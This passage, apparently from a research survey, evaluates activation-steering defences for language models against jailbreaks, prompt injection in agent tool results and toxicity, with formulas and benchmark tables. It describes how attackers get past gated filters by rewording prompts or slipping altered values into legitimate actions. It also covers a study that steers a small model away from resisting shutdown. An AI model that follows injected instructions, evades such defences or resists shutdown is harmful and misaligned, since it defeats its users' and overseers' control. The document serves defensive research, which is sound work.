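1. Put the hidden states of many harmless prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix H, and find the directions u for which HHᵀu = 0. Since uᵀHHᵀu = ‖Hᵀu‖², every harmless state in the set is at right angles to such a u. These directions form the null space.
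2. Build the matrix P that keeps only the part of a state lying in the null space. Then Ph = 0 for every harmless state in the set.
3. Set Δ = WP, and choose W by regularised least squares so that WPh is close to r for a set of harmful prompts.

If h is a harmless state in the set, then Ph = 0, so the push WPh is also zero for any W and any λ. The same holds for a new prompt whose state is a weighted sum of states in the set. No gate is therefore needed to leave these states unchanged.

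The formula simplifies further. Every harmful example has the same target r, so the least-squares solution has the form Δ = raᵀ for some vector a in the null space, and the rule becomes

h' = h + λ(aᵀh)r

AlphaSteer adds an ordinary refusal vector whose strength depends on one dot product. CAST and AdaSteer also add a multiple of one vector, so the three methods differ mainly in how they compute the multiple.

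A small example shows what happens to unfamiliar prompts. Suppose that a state has three coordinates, that the third is 0 for all the harmless training prompts, and that it is 2 for the harmful ones. Ignoring the regularisation, a is (0, 0, 0.5). With λ = 1, the push is then:

| Prompt | Third coordinate | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, like the training set | 0 | none |
| Harmful, like the training set | 2 | r |
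| Harmless, unlike the training set | 1 | 0.5r |
| Harmless, unlike it in the opposite way | −1 | −0.5r |
| Harmful, disguised as harmless | 0 | none |

The constraint does not limit how AlphaSteer steers a harmless prompt whose state has a component in the null space. Such a prompt may get part of the refusal vector, more than the full vector, or a push away from refusal. AlphaSteer does not steer a harmful prompt whose state has no component there, so an attacker can evade the method even though it has no explicit trigger.

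Even for the training prompts, the push is only approximately zero. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, far more than the few thousand coordinates of a hidden state, so the harmless states have some component along almost every direction. They therefore count the directions in which harmless states vary least as part of the null space. If harmless states typically measure 0.1 along such a direction and harmful ones 1, the harmless prompts get about a tenth of the full push. If the harmful ones measure only 0.2, the harmless prompts get half. Raising λ increases the push on both groups.

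### Prompts that only look harmful

Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer blocked more jailbreaks than other steering methods while largely preserving the models' usefulness. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher outside comparison in *PatchBench*. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had actually answered. Another language model then wrote 19 harmful variations of each prompt, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts that resembled it. Five of the harmless prompts kept the structure of the request, and the other five reused its harmful words in an innocent context.

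The table averages their results over the four models. MMLU is the general-knowledge test mentioned earlier.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | 63.8% |
| Refusal vector, no gate | 90.3% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | 62.5% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | 57.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | 56.8% |

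All three selective methods did far less damage than the ungated vector, but they failed in different ways. CAST hardly affected accuracy on exam questions, which rarely resemble harmful requests and so seldom trigger the gate, but it did much worse on harmless prompts that do resemble them. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.07 points and reduced the share of these harmless prompts that the model answered from 97.1% to 70.8%.

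Comparing CAST with the ungated vector gives a rough estimate of how often CAST's gate fired by mistake. On Llama, the ungated vector cut the share of harmless prompts answered by 49 percentage points, and CAST cut it by 26. If both applied the same push, the gate fired on about half of the harmless prompts that the vector would make the model refuse. On Mistral-7B, the same estimate is about a fifth. Both estimates are much higher than would be expected from Lee and colleagues' results on their harmless prompts.

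AlphaSteer answered the largest share of similar harmless prompts on average, but its MMLU score fell by about ten points on both Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. A push that vanishes on harmless input should not cause this loss, unless exam questions lie partly outside the space that the harmless training prompts cover. That seems likely, because Sheng and colleagues drew these prompts from Alpaca and CoCoNot, which consist of requests to an assistant rather than exam questions with worked examples. On Llama, AlphaSteer answered only 73.8% of the similar harmless prompts, and most of the prompts it wrongly refused shared the harmful request's structure rather than its words.

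The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. CAST scored 0% on mathematics in Sheng and colleagues' comparison, presumably because its gate triggered steering on the math problems, but it barely changed MMLU scores in *PatchBench*. Canesse and colleagues tuned all the methods on a shared validation set, which makes their comparison fairer than one in which designers test their own method against others.

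### Changing one coordinate in twenty

Jailbreak Antidote restricts which coordinates of the state change. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, find a safety direction d, the main direction of variation among the states of harmless and harmful prompts. They then keep only its largest entries:

h' = h + α(d ⊙ m)

The mask m is 1 for the k% of coordinates where d is largest in absolute value and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The method changes the last prompt token's state at several layers. It has no trigger, so it makes the same change for every prompt.

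Shen and colleagues tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests and ten kinds of attack. Changing about 5% of a state's coordinates (about 205 in a state with 4,096) gave nearly the same balance of safety and usefulness as changing all of them. The steering strength α mattered more, since raising it made the models safer but also more likely to refuse borderline harmless requests.

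A push that changes few coordinates can still be long. For example, the push d = (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) has Euclidean length 1. Keeping only its first entry changes a quarter of the coordinates, but the push is still 90% as long. To move the state as far along d as the full push does, the shortened push would have to be scaled up until it was 11% longer than the full one. By the L1 norm, which SaP uses, it would still be about 31% shorter.

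Changing only 5% of the coordinates is enough, which supports the view that a few coordinates carry most of the safety direction. Leaving out the changes to the other 95% gave about the same results, so the finding does not show that those changes were harmful. The coordinates left unchanged also do not stay that way for long, because the next layer mixes all the coordinates together.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Jailbreak Antidote blocked 76.6% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, 69.6% on Qwen2.5-7B and 41.6% on Gemma-2-9B. AdaSteer blocked more on all three models. With Jailbreak Antidote, the share of harmless requests that each model answered fell by about three percentage points, a small drop for a method without a trigger.

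### The smallest strength that works

Unlike these methods, the one in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) looks for the smallest steering strength that works, though only among five fixed values. The small Qwen model reads a scenario in which someone is about to shut down a process, then chooses between STOP, which accepts the shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. The steering is meant to change KEEP to STOP without affecting unrelated decisions.

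The steering direction v comes from the slope of the model's preference for KEEP over STOP, averaged over 24 training scenarios. The procedure is as follows:

1. A classifier estimates whether the prompt concerns a shutdown. If the probability is below 0.45, nothing changes.
2. If the model already prefers STOP, nothing changes either.
3. Otherwise, the software tries pushes of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the state's length, in that order. It keeps the first one that turns KEEP into STOP and lowers the probability of KEEP. The two valid answers must also retain at least half of the total probability and lose no more than 0.02 of it.
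4. If all five fail, the original answer stands.

Step 3 tests the model's actual output, unlike the earlier triggers. A probe can wrongly classify a state as having become safe, so the software checks whether the answer changed. This takes up to five extra runs, and for a free-text answer each run would have to produce enough text to judge.

Davaripour chose this rule from 160 candidates using 240 training scenarios, then tested it on 192 others, half of them about shutdowns. Each scenario appeared twice, with the order of the two answers swapped. The classifier detected 72 of the 96 shutdown scenarios, which made 144 presentations. The model preferred KEEP in 84 of these, and steering changed only two of the 84 to STOP. On a smaller validation set, steering changed two out of 39.

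All four changes needed a push of 10% or 20%, and all occurred when the model itself was to be shut down. In each case, the model already chose STOP when the answers came in the other order, so it was probably close to undecided. With five attempts per prompt, a random direction might also change a few answers that close. Davaripour acknowledges that separating the two effects would require a baseline with the same number of attempts.

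No decision changed in the 192 presentations of unrelated tasks, but this is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems, because the classifier wrongly flagged only eight of those scenarios (16 presentations) and the rest could not have changed. Zero changes in 16 presentations is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 17%. The unrelated tasks also had no KEEP or STOP answer, so the rule may have had no change to accept.

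The study shows that one can build a minimum-step rule, but not that such a rule would make a capable model accept shutdown. It used a model with 0.8 billion parameters and fictional shutdowns, and it measured the model's preference between two letters.

### A defence without a detector

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, argues against conditional steering. The method defends AI agents against prompt injections hidden in tool results, such as web pages and emails. It applies steering to every token of every tool result, whether or not the text looks suspicious, and leaves the user's request and the system prompt alone. It doesn't use a detector to decide when to act, so an attacker can't evade it by fooling one.

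For each model, Russinovich finds the direction d that separates injections the model followed from those it resisted. The edit subtracts it and restores the original length:

h' = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here σ is the usual spread of states along d, and α sets the strength. The edit applies at three layers to the tokens the model reads, not to those it writes. Before using a direction, Russinovich checks that subtracting it makes the model follow fewer injections and, where there is room for an increase, that adding it makes the model follow more. One direction was another example of a good classifier that steers poorly. It separated attacks cleanly, but steering with it left their success rate almost unchanged (29.9% compared with 30.3%).

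The main test used 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks while reading text that contains injections:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With CounterSteer | Harmless tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
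| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

On gpt-oss-20b, all the remaining successes came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. CounterSteer does not try to prevent those.

Steering can reduce performance more than it does on the harmless tasks when a model has to reason closely about the edited text. With test questions placed inside a tool result, gpt-oss-20b did as well as before on grade-school mathematics, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points and its score for following instructions fell by 15.2. Two random directions of the same size reduced performance on harmless AgentDojo tasks even more than the fitted direction. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from the size of the change, which selecting a narrow span does not reduce within that span.

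### Can an attacker evade the trigger?

An attacker can get past a gate by rewording a prompt until it falls just below the threshold and reaches the undefended model. Russinovich's results show this problem in text filters. On gpt-oss-20b, the PromptGuard-2 filter cut successful attacks from 48.3% to 20.5% with no loss of performance on harmless tasks. But when an automated attacker rewrote its injections against the live defence, it succeeded nearly as often as with no defence. PIGuard, a stricter filter, let through only 1.1% of the ordinary attacks but reduced performance on harmless tasks to 58.2%.

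CounterSteer reduced the same automated attacker's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%. In a separate test, an attacker who knew the exact vector and strength, and optimised against them, succeeded in 2 of 52 cases.

Even with no detector to evade, an attacker can look for wordings that work despite the fixed push, because its strength and direction are limited. The easiest wordings were bland corrections that put the attacker's value into an otherwise legitimate action, such as a different account number in a payment. An attacker with 24 wordings to try succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 against the undefended model. Russinovich did not test injections written specifically to have a small component along d.

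A gated defence can also resist attacks well. AGRI uses a probe to detect injections and inserts a warning into the model's reasoning when the probe fires. In Russinovich's reimplementation on gpt-oss-20b, the automated attacker succeeded 14.3% of the time against AGRI, slightly less often than against CounterSteer, but AGRI's performance on harmless tasks was lower (78.0% compared with 90.6%). On Qwen3-30B, AGRI did not reduce performance on harmless tasks but let through more ordinary attacks (10.0% compared with 7.2%). When AGRI failed, the probe had often fired correctly, but the model followed the injection anyway. The weak point was therefore the correction, as in BarrierSteer's test of its trigger with fixed pushes.

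The cleanest test would apply CounterSteer's correction with and without a gate. Russinovich did not adopt CAST's gate, and mentions only that AlphaSteer did worse than the fixed vector in a pilot. Always-on editing therefore plausibly works better than conditional editing, but these comparisons change the correction as well as the gating.

### A narrow span or the whole input

How many harmless tasks each approach disrupts depends on how often it touches harmless text. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 harmless requests, 200 of which involve tool results. An always-on edit to tool results that spoils 5.6% of those tasks, the loss on gpt-oss-20b, would spoil about 11. A gate that checks every prompt and adds 1.4 percentage points to the refusal rate, as CAST did for Hermes 2 Pro, would cause 14 extra refusals. If all 1,000 requests involved tool results, the always-on edit would spoil 56 tasks.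 The figures come from different models and threats, but they show why always editing a narrow span can disrupt fewer tasks than editing selectively across all prompts.

Always-on editing suits tool results because the software that runs the agent already knows where they begin and end. Tool results are also mostly data, so an agent loses little if it stops treating them as instructions.

Neither reason applies to jailbreaks. Harmful and harmless requests both arrive in the user's message, and the model has to treat both as instructions before it can answer them. Always pushing the model toward refusal there is ungated steering, and in Canesse and colleagues' tests, a model steered this way answered only about half of the similar harmless prompts. A designer therefore has to use some kind of trigger for the user's message and accept the risk that an attacker will get past it.

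## Effects on fluency and diversity

The size of a correction to a hidden state only roughly predicts what a reader will notice, so researchers also measure the text. They usually use perplexity, human ratings of naturalness, the similarity between prompt and answer, and the share of word sequences that do not repeat. Each measure can give a good score to some kind of bad text. The published results for LiSeCo rely mainly on human ratings, while those for BRT-Align rely mainly on prompt-answer similarity and the share of non-repeating sequences, so they do not allow a direct comparison of the two methods.

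### Perplexity and human ratings

Perplexity, as mentioned earlier, measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. The formula uses the probability of each token, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token))

If every token has a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. Fluent text usually has low perplexity, but repetitive text can have even lower perplexity. Suppose a 30-token answer consists of one three-token phrase repeated ten times. If the scoring model assigns a probability of 0.05 to each of the first three tokens and 0.9 to each of the other 27, the perplexity is about 1.5, much lower than for good prose.

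Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found the same problem in practice. They used several methods, including steering, to make eight models write about concepts such as carrots, and had a larger language model rate the fluency of the output. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was 0. A text that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.31.

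Among the measures that take little compute, the number of different words divided by the total number of words predicted fluency best, with a correlation of 0.81. It worked well because the typical failure was crude repetition. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough for methods that damage text in subtler ways, as one would expect a small correction to do.

In Skifstad and colleagues' tests, described earlier, a fixed mean shift removed most of Gemma-2-2B's toxicity without raising perplexity. That is a good sign, but the text could have become more repetitive without its perplexity rising.

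People can easily tell text stuck in a loop from good prose, but their ratings are slow to collect, so samples tend to be small. The results also depend heavily on the question raters are asked. In the LiSeCo study, raters judged how natural a short paragraph reads, from 1 (gibberish) to 5 (completely natural), so a well-written paragraph unrelated to the prompt could get a 5.

### Coherence and diversity

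Karnik and Bansal measure "coherence" as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the answer, which are vectors that represent the meaning of each text. The score measures shared subject matter rather than logic, and an answer that merely repeats the prompt scores 1. Still, Macocco and colleagues found that a similar score had a correlation of 0.83 with the judge model's ratings of how well the text followed the instruction. They also found that refusals could score high by restating the request. For example, when asked to tell a secret, one model replied, "I don't have secrets to share."

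The "diversity" score counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. For n = 2, 3 and 4, it divides the number of different n-grams in the answer by the total number, then multiplies the three shares. Take the nine words "it was cold it was cold it was cold":

| n | All n-grams | Different n-grams | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.500 |

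The product is about 0.08. "It was cold and it was dark and it was late" scores 0.62, although nothing is wrong with it. Nine random words score 1 if no pair of adjacent words repeats. The measure therefore detects loops well, but it also penalises deliberate repetition and cannot detect nonsense.

The score also depends on length, because a longer answer has more chances to repeat common phrases such as "of the". A one-line refusal usually scores close to 1. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) therefore supplements a similar measure with a version that adjusts for length.

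### How natural LiSeCo's text reads

Cheng and colleagues rated the naturalness of the generated texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. LiSeCo's ratings stayed high on openings that the unsteered models had continued with toxic text. Its texts were rated less natural when p, the highest toxicity probability the operator tolerates, was lower, and this effect was clearest on Mistral-7B. Lowering p would be expected to have this effect, because LiSeCo's formula requires a margin past the probe's 50% boundary that is more than five times as large for p = 0.01 as for p = 0.3.

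Activation addition did much worse. Cheng and colleagues built a steering vector from the words "toxicity" and "kindness" and tried it at three layers and three strengths. Every setting produced sequences of repeated tokens. In one example, Llama-3-8B repeatedly wrote "deeds" and "kindnesses", and at higher strengths it wrote only slashes and colons.

This shows how badly an overly strong vector can damage text, but not that LiSeCo does less damage than a vector of well-chosen strength. None of the tested strengths was low enough to leave the text intact. A fairer test would weaken the vector until it removed as much toxicity as LiSeCo, then compare the ratings.

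LiSeCo can break down in a similar way. The paper includes continuations of the opening "Every Monday we publish the most unbelievable stories" for each model and several values of p. Those from Llama and Pythia stayed readable throughout, but Mistral's did not:

| Limit p | Mistral's continuation with LiSeCo |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Readable, about climbing mishaps |
| 0.3 | Readable, and close to the unsteered text |
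| 0.1 | Begins normally, then runs words together and ends in a string of quotation marks |
| 0.01 | A few fragments of words, then quotation marks |

One opening is weak evidence of how often this happens, and an average rating can hide a minority of broken texts. Mistral was the only model whose share of toxic continuations stayed below p, but some of that success may come from broken text, since a string of quotation marks is not toxic. One could check this by measuring toxicity only among the continuations that the raters found natural.

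Cheng and colleagues also computed perplexity, but it did not correlate with their ratings in a sample of 500 continuations. They attribute this to activation addition, whose repetitive output had low perplexity. If they are right, perplexity might still be useful for comparing texts without such repetition.

The outputs of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral were low in toxicity and high in naturalness without any steering. LiSeCo's main advantage over them in this test was that it needed far less training.

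### What BRT-Align does to the text

The table below compares SaP with the Bellman version of BRT-Align on prompts that the unsteered model answered unsafely. The figures are averages over three datasets and five training runs.

| Model | Coherence: SaP | Coherence: BRT-Align | Diversity: SaP | Diversity: BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.564 | 0.466 | 0.193 | 0.355 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.607 | 0.523 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
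| Ministral-8B | 0.550 | 0.416 | 0.491 | 0.422 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.586 | 0.564 | 0.568 | 0.546 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.529 | 0.487 | 0.348 | 0.348 |

BRT-Align's answers were less similar to the prompt on every model. Their diversity was much higher on Qwen2-1.5B but lower on Ministral-8B. The Ministral-8B scores varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.13 for coherence and 0.12 for diversity. The final-score version of BRT-Align had a diversity of 0.489 on that model, almost the same as SaP. The drop in diversity may therefore come from one or two bad runs.

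SaP is also a poor baseline for judging damage, because it changes the text too. On Qwen2-1.5B, SaP reduced diversity over all prompts from 0.333 to 0.234, so part of BRT-Align's apparent gain on that model comes from this drop. SaP also ran with its default settings, whereas Karnik and Bansal chose BRT-Align's settings partly for high coherence and diversity.

The comparison with no steering is more informative. It covers all prompts, but only one training run:

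| Model | Coherence: no steering | Coherence: BRT-Align | Diversity: no steering | Diversity: BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.545 | 0.518 | 0.333 | 0.402 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.617 | 0.605 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.551 | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.618 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.421 | 0.423 | 0.645 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.403 | 0.404 | 0.482 | 0.456 |

Most of the changes are very small. A filter that rarely acts should produce small average changes, even if it does a lot of damage to the answers it alters, because it leaves most answers untouched.

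Qwen2-1.5B is the exception, and its scores suggest that the filter did not act rarely. Only about 8% of that model's unsteered answers were unsafe. With steering, the answers to those prompts had an average diversity of 0.355. Even if the unsteered answers had zero diversity, this change would have raised the overall average by only about 0.03. The average rose by 0.069, so a large part of the rise must come from prompts whose answers were already safe. This fits the early trigger that Karnik and Bansal chose for this model.

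RE-Control changes every token, yet it altered the same model's scores less. Its coherence was 0.552 and its diversity 0.325, both close to the unsteered values. A method that steers only when triggered can therefore change the text more than one that steers every token. These smaller changes do not make RE-Control the better method, because it also made far fewer unsafe answers safe.

The fall in diversity on gpt-oss-20b probably comes from some other difference between the steered and unsteered runs, perhaps in the software, rather than from the steering itself. SaP, RE-Control and both versions of BRT-Align all scored between 0.454 and 0.457, compared with 0.482 for no steering. It would be odd for such different methods to reduce diversity by almost the same amount.

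### Does BRT-Align preserve diversity?

Karnik and Bansal conclude that BRT-Align makes answers safer while preserving diversity and coherence. The diversity scores support the narrower claim that the method usually doesn't make an answer more repetitive.

In the snowstorm example quoted earlier, Llama2-7B was given the prompt "Regardless of your current feelings, how would". Without steering, its output contained a disturbing question twice, with small changes. With steering, the output contained a question about being a snowstorm, then a description of being cold, amazed and a little scared. The steered text is inoffensive and mostly grammatical, but it makes little sense.

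In the two published excerpts, the unsteered text has a diversity of about 0.33 and the steered text about 0.79, counting only words. The score more than doubled because the model stopped repeating itself. Neither this score nor the offensive-language classifier can detect that the question in the steered text is absurd. A coherence score would not help much either, since the prompt hardly has a topic for the output to follow.

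Greedy decoding makes such gains more likely, because it easily leads to loops even without steering. In the LiSeCo paper's example, the unsteered Llama-3-8B introduced a footballer "banned for life for biting an opponent" three times in a row. Almost any disturbance can break such a loop and raise the model's diversity score. This may have happened in many of Qwen2-1.5B's safe answers, though testing it would require the random-push control suggested earlier.

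A good correction may have to lower coherence. In one of the paper's examples, a patient asked for advice on a method of self-harm. The unsteered Qwen2-1.5B gave advice, using the patient's own terms. The steered model asked why the patient wanted to do this, which is a much better answer but shares less of the request's wording. A fall in average coherence can therefore mean either that steering worked or that it damaged the output. Comparing steered answers with good answers to the same prompts, written by people or by a safer model, would be more informative.

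Karnik and Bansal tuned the method by the sum of safety, coherence and diversity on one of the test sets, which adds to these problems. The sum weights diversity and safety equally. On Qwen2-1.5B, over all prompts, steering raised the safety rate by 0.048 and diversity by 0.069, and lowered coherence by 0.027. The gain in diversity, meaning less repetition, therefore added more to the sum than the gain in safety, and more than twice what the loss of coherence took away.

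Finally, the score does not measure variety between answers. The experiments used greedy decoding, which produces only one answer per prompt with or without the filter, so they could not have detected a filter that makes a model give everyone nearly the same reply.

### Stronger steering and less fluent text

Other studies, mostly using fixed vectors, have measured how fluency changes with the amount of steering. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tested adding the vector to each token with a fixed probability, a simple way to steer less often. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens.

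Much of the usual steering therefore seems unnecessary, at least for toxicity. But to get the best results while steering fewer tokens, the researchers generally had to steer each one more strongly. All of these runs also used safeguards, such as restoring the hidden state's length and penalising repeated tokens, so steering without them would probably have damaged the text more.

The random method would be a useful control for least-restrictive filters. A trigger helps only if it produces safer or more fluent text than steering the same share of tokens at random.

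The loss of fluency from steering can also add up across layers. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), perplexity rose steeply when three or more layers were steered using the more effective layer-selection methods, mainly for one of the tested behaviours. It stayed flat as layers were added if the total steering strength was kept roughly constant. The total strength therefore mattered more than the number of layers, which is a concern for LiSeCo and activation capping because neither limits the total.

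Steering strength has no common scale, so the raw number is a poor measure of how gentle a method is. For one task, *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense and aspect, searched for good settings among strengths from 5 to 40 for Llama-3-8B and from 200 to 800 for Qwen-2-7B.

The best method can also depend on the measure. *VISPA* (2026) compared three ways of steering models toward chosen values. One produced the least gibberish and another the least repetition. Average perplexity rose from 13.98 without steering to 16.05 with it, which the paper calls minimal. This 15% increase may well be harmless, but perplexity alone is not enough to establish that.

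Macocco and colleagues found that whenever steering made base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, write about the chosen concept, their text became less fluent and followed the prompt less closely. Instruction-tuned models stayed fluent, but mostly because steering barely affected them. These results concern adding a concept, such as carrots, to the text. Removing toxicity may do less damage, because the model is free to write about anything else. Still, in some examples in *CircuitSteer* (2026), the less toxic text was flatter, less coherent, or less closely related to the original continuation.

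There is less evidence of this kind for BarrierSteer. Tran and colleagues focus their main comparison on attacks, refusals, general knowledge and mathematics. Most of the questions in these tests have short, fixed answers, so good scores do not show that longer answers read well.

### Variety between answers

Measuring variety between answers requires sampling several answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Surface Alignment* samples ten per prompt, pools their n-grams and counts how many are distinct. A model that gives the same answer ten times, with no repetition within the answer, scores 1 on Karnik and Bansal's measure, but only a tenth of its pooled n-grams are distinct. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of each answer overlaps with that of the others, on average.

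Steering may reduce the variety of a model's output. A correction that moves different hidden states toward the same place removes some of the differences between them, and steering toward refusal can replace many possible answers with one stock phrase. But a correction along one direction leaves thousands of other directions unchanged, so the effect could also be negligible.

The closest test of a minimal-change method is an old one. In *Representation Surgery* (2024), Singh and colleagues tried the two distribution-matching rules described earlier on GPT-2 large, a model from 2019. They applied each rule only to hidden states that were closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one, which gave the rules a simple trigger. The model then wrote 25 continuations, each at most 20 tokens long, for each of 10,000 non-toxic openings. The table gives the number of different n-grams divided by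 the number of tokens:

| Method | Single words | 2-grams | 3-grams | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 24.66 |
| Matching the mean | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 28.00 |
| Matching the mean and spread | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 30.7 |

These figures probably pool all 25 continuations, although the paper does not state this outright, because more than 58% of the words in a single 20-token text would normally be different. If so, matching the mean had no visible effect on variety, and matching the spread as well reduced it slightly. This fits the formulas, since only the second rule can shrink the differences between corrected states. The second rule also reduced toxicity more, so stronger steering alone might explain the lower variety.

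Macocco and colleagues measured similarity in meaning instead of wording. They sampled 1,000 continuations for each concept and method, then averaged the cosine similarity between all pairs. The more successfully a method added the concept, the more alike the continuations became. This happened partly because texts about the same concept, such as carrots, inevitably resemble one another, and partly because some models just repeated the word. One of the methods was Linear-AcT, which is also designed to move hidden states as little as possible on average. However, the researchers used steering to add a subject to every text, which a safety filter does not do.

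Steering can also increase variety. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models a test that asks for unrelated words. Their ten most common words made up 25.5% of the output on average, and contrastive activation addition reduced this to 18.9%. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), which used steering to generate text in languages with little training data, also found more variety in most cases, though not with Gemma-2-27B. Neither study steered for safety, but they suggest that the effect on variety depends on the direction and purpose of the steering.

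No published study seems to have measured how much sampled answers vary under LiSeCo, SaP, BarrierSteer or BRT-Align. A simple test would be to sample 25 answers to each of a few hundred harmless prompts, with the filter on and off, and compare how much the wording and meaning vary within each set. Creative requests would be especially useful, because users who ask for a story or a list of ideas are the most likely to notice if the answers become more alike.

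## Effects on capabilities, refusals and safety

Steering can make a model lose some of its knowledge or refuse harmless requests, even when its text stays fluent. Researchers check for these side effects by running the same benchmarks with and without steering. Tran and colleagues provide some of the most detailed results, because they tested BarrierSteer at seven strengths on four models.

### What extra strength buys

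BarrierSteer's strength setting, α, determines how much of a safety violation each correction tries to undo. The table gives results for Qwen2-1.5B at five of the seven strengths, in per cent:

| α | Ordinary attacks that succeed | Adapted attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 |
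| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 69.7 | 43.6 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 |

The harmless prompts are 250 questions from XSTest that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

The weakest setting already stops nearly all ordinary attacks, so a higher α helps only against attacks adapted to the defence. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 more than halves the success of adapted attacks and adds only about four refusals among the 250 prompts. Raising it to 0.1 roughly halves their success again but adds about 77 refusals. At 0.3, adapted attacks almost never succeed. Above 0.3, MMLU accuracy keeps falling with no clear gain in safety.

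At α = 1, Qwen2-1.5B keeps only about two-fifths of its lead over random guessing on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25% because each question has four options. It also refuses three-quarters of the harmless prompts, so part of its resistance to attack may come from refusing almost anything that sounds suspicious.

The cost also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points in the refusal rate at α = 0.1.

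### The same strength on different models

In their main comparison, Tran and colleagues report that BarrierSteer keeps the models useful. The table gives each score without steering and then with it:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
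| Llama-2-7B | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7% → 55.7% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The changes are small, except in Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score (GSM8K). Other defences can have larger side effects. For example, adding safety reminders to the prompt raised Llama-2-7B's refusals of harmless prompts to 68.0% and cut its GSM8K accuracy to 9.6%.

The good results depend on using a suitable α for each model. The paper gives α = 0.01 for this comparison, but only Qwen2-1.5B's scores match the strength-test results at that setting. The other three models' scores match the results at α = 0.1, where Qwen2-1.5B would have refused 60% of the harmless prompts.

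Ministral-8B is very sensitive to steering strength. When α rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its refusals of harmless prompts increase from 21% to 68%, and its GSM8K accuracy falls from 62.6% to 10.3%. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B tolerate much stronger steering, with GSM8K accuracies of 16.5% and 67.2% even at α = 1.

The drop on Ministral-8B may be less sudden than it looks, because the rows probably average different sets of training runs. Its GSM8K accuracy is also 9.5 points lower at α = 0.01 than at 0.1, so accuracy does not fall steadily as α rises. If each run used 50 attack prompts, as the undefended rates suggest, the average adapted-attack rate at α = 0.1 requires five runs, while the averages at 0.01 and 0.2 fit three.

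### Why did Qwen2-1.5B get worse at mathematics?

Qwen2-1.5B loses nearly half its GSM8K score even at α = 0.001, where MMLU and refusals hardly change. Several other defences have the same problem:

| Defence on Qwen2-1.5B | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.9% |
| Activation addition | 12.4% |
| Directional ablation | 13.1% |
| SaP | 12.6% |
| BarrierSteer | 13.0% |
| ReFT-r1 | 22.9% |
| Circuit Breaker | 26.7% |
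| Safety reminders in the prompt | 31.0% |

Circuit Breaker fine-tunes a small set of added weights to disrupt the model's processing of harmful requests. Like the four low-scoring methods, ReFT-r1 changes hidden states at layer 20, but it learns its direction by training on target answers.

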